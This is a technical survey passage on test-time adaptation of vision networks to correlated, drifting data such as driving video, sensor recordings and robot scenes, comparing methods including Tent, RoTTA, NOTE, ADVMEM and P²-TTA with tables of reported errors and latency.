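Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs that researchers digitally corrupted and arranged in an artificial order. In real video, neighbouring frames show the same object, and a driving system has to do more than classify it. Tests on real video clearly reproduce the failures of the early methods, but often show smaller or less certain gains from the later ones.

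### KITTI frames with artificial rain

Gong and colleagues tested NOTE and the older methods on 7,800 frames from KITTI, kept in their recorded order. They cropped each frame to its largest labelled object, so the network only had to choose one of nine classes. To add rain, they estimated distances in each frame and used them to render drops at an extreme rate of 200 millimetres an hour. The rain never changes, so this stream is correlated but has no drift.

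The table gives the errors (%) on KITTI and on two sets of wearable-sensor recordings, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Method | KITTI with rain | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 12.3 ± 2.3 | 62.6 ± 8.5 | 50.2 ± 2.2 |
| Test-batch statistics | 35.4 ± 0.5 | 68.6 ± 1.1 | 56.0 ± 0.9 |
| ONDA | 26.3 ± 0.5 | 69.3 ± 1.1 | 48.2 ± 1.5 |
| Tent | 39.6 ± 0.2 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 56.0 ± 0.8 |
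| CoTTA | 35.4 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 1.1 | 56.0 ± 0.9 |
| LAME | 11.3 ± 2.9 | 61.0 ± 10.0 | 50.7 ± 2.7 |
| NOTE | 10.9 ± 3.6 | 51.0 ± 5.6 | 45.4 ± 2.6 |

The early methods fail on KITTI, as they did on correlated CIFAR10-C. Using test-batch statistics nearly triples the source model's error, and the increase of 23 points is far larger than the variation between runs. Tent's training adds another four points.

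NOTE halved the source model's error on correlated CIFAR10-C, but on KITTI it leads the source model by only 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either result. LAME's lead of 1.0 point is also within the variation. NOTE also starts from a different network, which Gong and colleagues trained with IABN layers, so part of any real difference could come from the training. NOTE and LAME avoid the damage that the other methods do on KITTI, but the results don't show that either improves on the unadapted network.

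### Wearable sensors

NOTE does better on wearable-sensor data. It beats the source model by more than the standard deviations on both datasets, and these recordings have no artificial corruption added.

Adaptation during use probably contributed little to the gain on ExtraSensory. Each of the seven test users contributed between 401 and 850 samples, and NOTE updates once every 64 samples, so it made only 6 to 13 updates per person. Each update moves the stored means and variances 1% of the way to their new values, so they moved at most 12% of the way in total. NOTE's IABN layers are a more likely source of the improvement because they correct every sample from the start. KITTI was long enough for 121 updates, which is enough to move the statistics 70% of the way.

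### Runs of frames that show one object

In *ADVMEM*, Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) first measured how much repeated images of one object raise error. They filled each batch of the correlated CIFAR10-C stream with repeated images, as in a short video clip. RoTTA's error rose from 27.6% to 66.8%, above the source model's 44.1%, and CoTTA's rose from 75.5% to 89.1%.

Alhuwaider and colleagues then built a benchmark from real video, called Inherent Temporal Dependencies (ITD). Its clips come from TrackingNet, a collection of videos with a box drawn around one moving object. They cropped every fifth frame to the box plus a small margin, which gave a tracklet, or sequence of pictures, for each object. ITD contains over 220,000 pictures of about 23,000 objects in 21 classes. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on half of the data and applied the usual corruptions at severity 5 to the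 test frames.

The table gives average errors (%) for three ways of ordering the test frames. SHOT-IM, an older method, makes each prediction more confident but keeps the average prediction spread over all classes.

| Order of the frames | Tent | SHOT-IM | RoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame per object, shuffled | 46.8 | 39.3 | 53.4 |
| Whole tracklets, classes in random order | 94.0 | 94.7 | 51.3 |
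| Whole tracklets, classes in bursts | 94.0 | 95.1 | 79.3 |

Tent and SHOT-IM do little or no better on tracklets than random guessing, which would give an error of 95.2% with 21 equally common classes. SHOT-IM fails because its loss favors predictions spread over every class. If a batch shows one bird 64 times, this loss pushes the network to label most of those images as something else.

RoTTA handles tracklets well as long as the next object can belong to any class. Its error rises by 28 percentage points when classes also arrive in bursts, which Alhuwaider and colleagues report as a drop of 28%. This result and the CIFAR10-C experiment suggest that RoTTA can handle either repeated objects or bursts of a class, but not both at once. Real video often contains both, as when a camera on a motorway follows one car for several seconds and then another.

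For ITD, Alhuwaider and colleagues used a Dirichlet concentration of 0.0001, a thousand times lower than the usual 0.1, so nearly all objects of a class arrive together. The length of the tracklets is uncertain. The totals give fewer than ten pictures per object, but the appendix describes tracklets of 64 frames that each fill a batch. With ten pictures per object, a batch of 64 would show six or seven objects, a much easier case for the normalisation statistics.

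### Filling the memory before deployment

Alhuwaider and colleagues blame RoTTA's initially empty memory. With 21 classes and 64 slots, RoTTA's quota is about three images per class, so a class stops growing once it has four. If the stream began with a long run of birds, the memory would hold only four images labelled "bird", possibly all of the same bird, and the network would compute its statistics from those four and train on them.

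Their remedy, ADVMEM, fills the memory before the stream starts and needs no training data:

1. It creates a picture of random noise and assigns it a random class.
2. It changes the pixels by gradient descent until the network assigns the picture to that class.
3. It stores the picture and repeats the process until the memory is full.

The host method then runs as usual, and real pictures gradually replace the artificial ones. OriTTA later also used artificial images, but to set fixed targets for each class rather than to fill a memory.

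The remedy helped SHOT-IM most. With classes in random order, giving SHOT-IM an empty RoTTA memory left its error at 93.4%, but first filling the memory with artificial pictures lowered it to 48.9%. Because these pictures soon leave the memory on such a mixed stream, much of the damage must have happened in the first few updates. Tent's error fell from 93.8% to 78.9%, while RoTTA's hardly changed.

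On the stream with bursts, ADVMEM lowered RoTTA's error from 79.3% to 75.5%. Filling the memory with real training images instead lowered it only to 78.2%. The table compares the errors (%) of RoTTA and the source model on some of the 14 corruptions in this test. The source model's errors come from the shuffled single frames, because Alhuwaider and colleagues didn't report its errors on tracklets. Frame order doesn't affect an unadapted model, but the two sets of frames aren't identical, so the comparison is indirect.

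| Corruption | Source model | RoTTA, bursts | RoTTA with ADVMEM, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93.8 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| Contrast | 86.6 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| Fog | 70.6 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Pixelation | 39.1 | 77.1 | 61.3 |
| Brightness | 31.4 | 67.2 | 62.8 |
| Average of all 14 | 63.2 | 79.3 | 75.5 |

Even with ADVMEM, RoTTA's error rate is probably about 12 points higher than an unadapted network's. RoTTA still helps on noise and low contrast, where the unadapted network fails almost completely, but it roughly doubles the error under changed brightness. Yuan and colleagues' results on CIFAR10-C already showed some harm on mild corruptions, and repeated objects make that harm far worse.

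Alhuwaider and colleagues also varied the severity within each clip, so that fog, for example, thickened and thinned while the camera followed one object. Averaged over six corruptions, RoTTA's error was 40.0% when classes came in random order and 65.6% when they came in bursts. Adding ADVMEM barely changed the random-order error, which rose to 40.2%. The order of the classes therefore matters about as much when conditions vary as when they stay fixed.

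### Segmentation in bad weather

A driving system must locate the road, the pavement and pedestrians, so researchers also test adaptation on segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the area where the prediction and the truth agree on that class, divided by the total area that either of them covers, and mIoU is the average over all classes.

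Wang, Fink and colleagues tested CoTTA on driving data when they introduced it in 2022. They trained a network on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes in good weather, and then tested it on ACDC, which contains street scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They presented the four conditions one after another and repeated the sequence ten times. Without adaptation, the network scored 56.7%. CoTTA, which adapts all the weights, scored 58.6%, and Tent scored 52.3%. CoTTA's gain of 1.9 points was far smaller than its gain on shuffled CIFAR10-C, where it more than halved the error. The ACDC images are single frames selected from recorded drives, so this stream has real weather but lacks the nearly identical consecutive frames of continuous video.

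The synthetic drives in SHIFT keep their frames in order, so they combine correlation with gradual drift. Good results on them would still need to be confirmed on video from real cameras.

### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images into a planned path for the car. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted six such networks on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. They kept the frames in order, carried each network's changes from one frame to the next, and restored its original weights at the end of each scene. The images are real, but most tests add artificial noise or weather.

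P²-TTA changes only the affine parameters of some layer-normalisation layers, so it avoids the batch statistics that fail on correlated streams. It updates about 0.01% of the weights, according to the paper's counts. The 0.11% given in the text is ten times too high.

The loss has two parts:

L = entropy of the perception outputs + λ · (predicted position − observed position)²

The first part makes the network more confident about the objects it detects, as in Tent. The second compares an earlier plan with what the car did. Suppose the network predicted that the car would move 5.0 metres by the next frame, but it moved 5.6. The squared error is 0.36. P²-TTA runs the network on the previous frame again and changes the parameters so the prediction comes closer to 5.6.

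P²-TTA limits each update with three safeguards. It keeps a running average of the parameters, which moves 20% of the way towards the current values at each frame. No parameter may lie more than 0.005 from this average. Finally, P²-TTA accepts an update only if it lowers the squared position error, and otherwise restores the previous parameters.

For example, if the average is 1.000 and an update proposes 1.010, P²-TTA cuts the value to 1.005. If it accepts the update, the average becomes 1.001, and the next frame can bring the parameter up to 1.006. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit slows drift but doesn't stop it. Over the roughly 40 labelled frames of a 20-second nuScenes scene, the average can move by at most 0.04. At the same rate, it could move by several units in an hour of driving. Because of the resets after each scene, these tests can't detect the slow collapse that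 RoTTA suffered on long streams.

The table gives the results with Gaussian noise at severity 5. The path error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. A collision means the planned path would have hit something in the recording.

| Network | Path error: clean | Noisy | Adapted | Collisions (%): clean | Noisy | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
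| ST-P3 | 3.28 | 5.29 | 4.60 | 1.61 | 5.13 | 4.03 |
| UniAD | 0.94 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Adaptation improved every network on both measures. Fang and colleagues report a recovery rate, which is the share of the added error or collisions that adaptation removes. Noise added 0.44 metres to UniAD's path error, and adaptation removed 0.13 metres of that, or 29.5%. The average recovery for path error is 36.4%, but this is inflated by a rate of 94.8% for CoIRL-AD, whose error had risen by only two centimetres. Without that network, the average is 24.7%. The average for collisions is 30.0%, and no single network skews it in this way. Even with adaptation,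 UniAD's plans lead to two and a half times as many collisions as its plans on clean images.

Fang and colleagues also tested gradual change by raising the severity of low contrast over ten frames and lowering it over the next ten, without resetting the parameters in between. Across five networks, adaptation reduced path error by 9.6% and collisions by 15.5% on average. Much of this came from ST-P3, the weakest network. The other four averaged reductions of about 8% in path error and 9% in collisions. P²-TTA also slightly improved the averages on clean images, unlike RoTTA, which did harm in easy conditions.

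Older methods also helped on UniAD when Fang and colleagues used them with the same two-part loss. Tent recovered 15.6% of the path error and 10.5% of the collisions. EATA recovered 13.5% of the path error and 31.8% of the collisions, and a variant of it recovered 32.8% of the collisions, close to P²-TTA's 34.8%. None of them made driving worse, in contrast to Tent's results on KITTI. The networks' layer normalisation, the short scenes and the measured position of the car may all have contributed to this difference.

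### The recorded driver as a teacher

Unlike entropy and pseudo-labels, the position term gives P²-TTA evidence from outside the network. In the nuScenes tests, however, that evidence came from a human driver, so P²-TTA learned, one frame late, what a competent person did in the same situation. The path error also measures how closely the plan follows that driver, so the loss and the score have the same target.

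A car that follows its own plans would get weaker feedback. If fog hides a bend and the network plans to drive straight on, the car does so, and its observed position closely matches the prediction even though the plan is dangerous. The position error would still show that the car had skidded or braked late, but no longer what a good driver would have done.

Testing the loss terms separately also shows that a closer match to the recorded path doesn't guarantee safer plans. With all the safeguards but only the position term, UniAD's path error fell from 1.38 to 1.29 metres, while its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. With only the entropy term, the collision rate fell to 0.83% but the path error hardly changed. Using both terms reduced the path error to 1.25 metres and the collision rate to 0.72%. The collision rate was 0.81% with both terms and no safeguards, and 0.96% with every safeguard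 except the test that accepts or rejects updates, so the other two safeguards did not reduce collisions on their own.

Fang and colleagues used two simulators to test what happens when a car follows the planned path. NAVSIM simulates the drive for a few seconds and scores its safety, progress and comfort, but the other vehicles don't react to the simulated car. P²-TTA updated the network once for each sample, then restored its original weights. All seven networks improved, by 0.2 to 0.8 points on a 100-point scale.

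Bench2Drive is a closed-loop simulator, in which the car's actions change what it sees next. Fang and colleagues illustrate a case in which another vehicle cuts in. The unadapted UniAD has a sideswipe collision, and the adapted version finishes the route without one. A single avoided collision can't establish a collision rate. In a closed loop, a bad update also changes where the car goes and therefore which images it adapts to next, a risk that recorded data can't show.

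All these driving results come from recordings and simulators. They don't measure how a fleet in service would behave, with each car adapting to its own routes and weather. After a few hours, two cars that left the factory with identical networks would have different ones, and the results of safety tests on the original network would no longer fully apply to either car.

### When predictions arrive late

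The standard online error ignores how long a method takes. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested nine methods in three situations where time matters:

- Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses any batch that passes while it is busy.
- A user waits for each answer, and the value of a correct answer falls with the delay.
- The system has a fixed amount of time to spend on adaptation over the whole stream, and then continues without updating.

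In the first case, the score is the share of batches that the system processes, multiplied by its accuracy on them. If batches arrive every 39.9 milliseconds and Tent takes 97.1 milliseconds to process each one, it processes 41.2% of them. Its accuracy on those is 40.3%, so it scores 16.6%.

In the second case, each correct answer has the value

κ = 1 / (1 + d / (T − λ))

where d is the extra delay, λ is the normal processing time, and T is the total waiting time at which an answer loses half its value. With λ = 39.9 and T = 50 milliseconds, Tent's extra delay of about 57 milliseconds leaves its answers with 15% of their value.

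The table shows the strictest version of each situation, with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Higher scores are better, and the first score is ordinary accuracy with no time limit.

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | No time limit (%) | Fixed arrivals (%) | Waiting user (%) | One second for adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| LAME | 40.3 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
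| Test-batch statistics | 41.1 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Training takes far more time than recomputing normalisation statistics, and under strict time limits the extra accuracy can't make up for the delay. To match the accuracy of using test-batch statistics when batches arrive at fixed intervals, ETA would need 75.1% accuracy on the batches it processes, and SAR would need an impossible 149.5%.

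Tent fails differently in the last column, where it stops updating after one second of adaptation per corruption, or about 2% of the stream. Its accuracy on the rest is 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to its running statistics, which are still based on too few batches at that point. SHOT-IM keeps the source model's running statistics, and its accuracy is 32.2%.

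These limits are very strict because batches arrive on a fixed schedule that leaves the system only about one millisecond to spare per batch. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the ranking was almost the same as without a time limit. Across 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, ETA was best in 103, and CMF, which was most often best without a limit, was best in 29.

The strictest test supplies 64 images every 39.9 milliseconds, as many as about 53 cameras produce at 30 frames a second, so it resembles the load on a busy server more than that in one car. A single camera at that frame rate takes more than two seconds to fill such a batch, and Tent's extra 58 milliseconds add little to that delay. In a car, adaptation time matters more for methods that update at every frame. P²-TTA takes 19.9 milliseconds per frame on average and 47.2 milliseconds for UniAD, long enough for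 a car at 50 km/h to travel about 65 centimetres. Fang and colleagues measured these times on a data-centre graphics card, and a car's computer may be slower.

Sreeram and colleagues shuffled their images, so their ranking doesn't apply directly to video. LAME did worse than the source model in all 240 cases, as expected on a shuffled stream. Using test-batch statistics worked well under the strictest time limits, but this is also the method that nearly tripled the error on KITTI. Correlation and time limits hurt different methods, so a fair test for driving would have to include both. Sreeram and colleagues propose combining their time limits with changing, unshuffled streams in future work.

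### Adapting only when conditions change

If conditions stay the same for minutes at a time, a system can save time by adapting only when they change. In *When to Adapt*, Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) developed a detector for such changes and tested it with robots that segment indoor and outdoor scenes, keeping the frames in order.

Their system builds on SemLA, which does all its training before deployment. SemLA trains a library of adapters, small sets of extra weights that each suit one kind of scene. During use, it computes a CLIP feature vector for each frame, finds the adapters whose training images had the most similar features, and merges them into the network. Repeating this for every frame is too slow for a robot's computer, and it is mostly unnecessary because the next frame usually shows the same place.

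Antonazzi and colleagues therefore monitor three signals and change the adapters only when several of them indicate a shift:

1. **Visual change** measures how far each frame's CLIP features lie from a running average of earlier frames. It looks for a sudden increase in this distance, then waits until the distance starts to fall again, which suggests that the robot has settled in the new place.
2. **Adapter mismatch** compares the distance to the nearest loaded adapter with the same distance just after the last change. If it has grown from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5.
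3. **Semantic drift** compares the objects that the network currently predicts with those after earlier changes. If two of the five most common classes are new, for example, the share of new classes is 0.4.

Antonazzi and colleagues report that the detector reduces the number of adaptations about a hundredfold while maintaining segmentation accuracy. At ten frames a second, SemLA changes its adapters 36,000 times an hour, and this reduction would leave about 360.

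Combining signals should reduce the false alarms that a change of class could cause in *RDUMB++*. New objects would raise the third signal, but the CLIP features might stay close to their average.

Gradual drift is harder to detect with the first signal, which requires the distance to rise ten times faster than its recent average. Steadily thickening fog may never cause such a jump. The second signal suits gradual drift better because it compares the present with the last adaptation, so small changes can add up.

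The detector can only choose among existing adapters, so someone has to collect and label images for each kind of scene before deployment. Test-time adaptation in the strict sense is meant to avoid this work. However, the robot never trains on its own predictions, so a wrong prediction can't alter the weights stored in the library.
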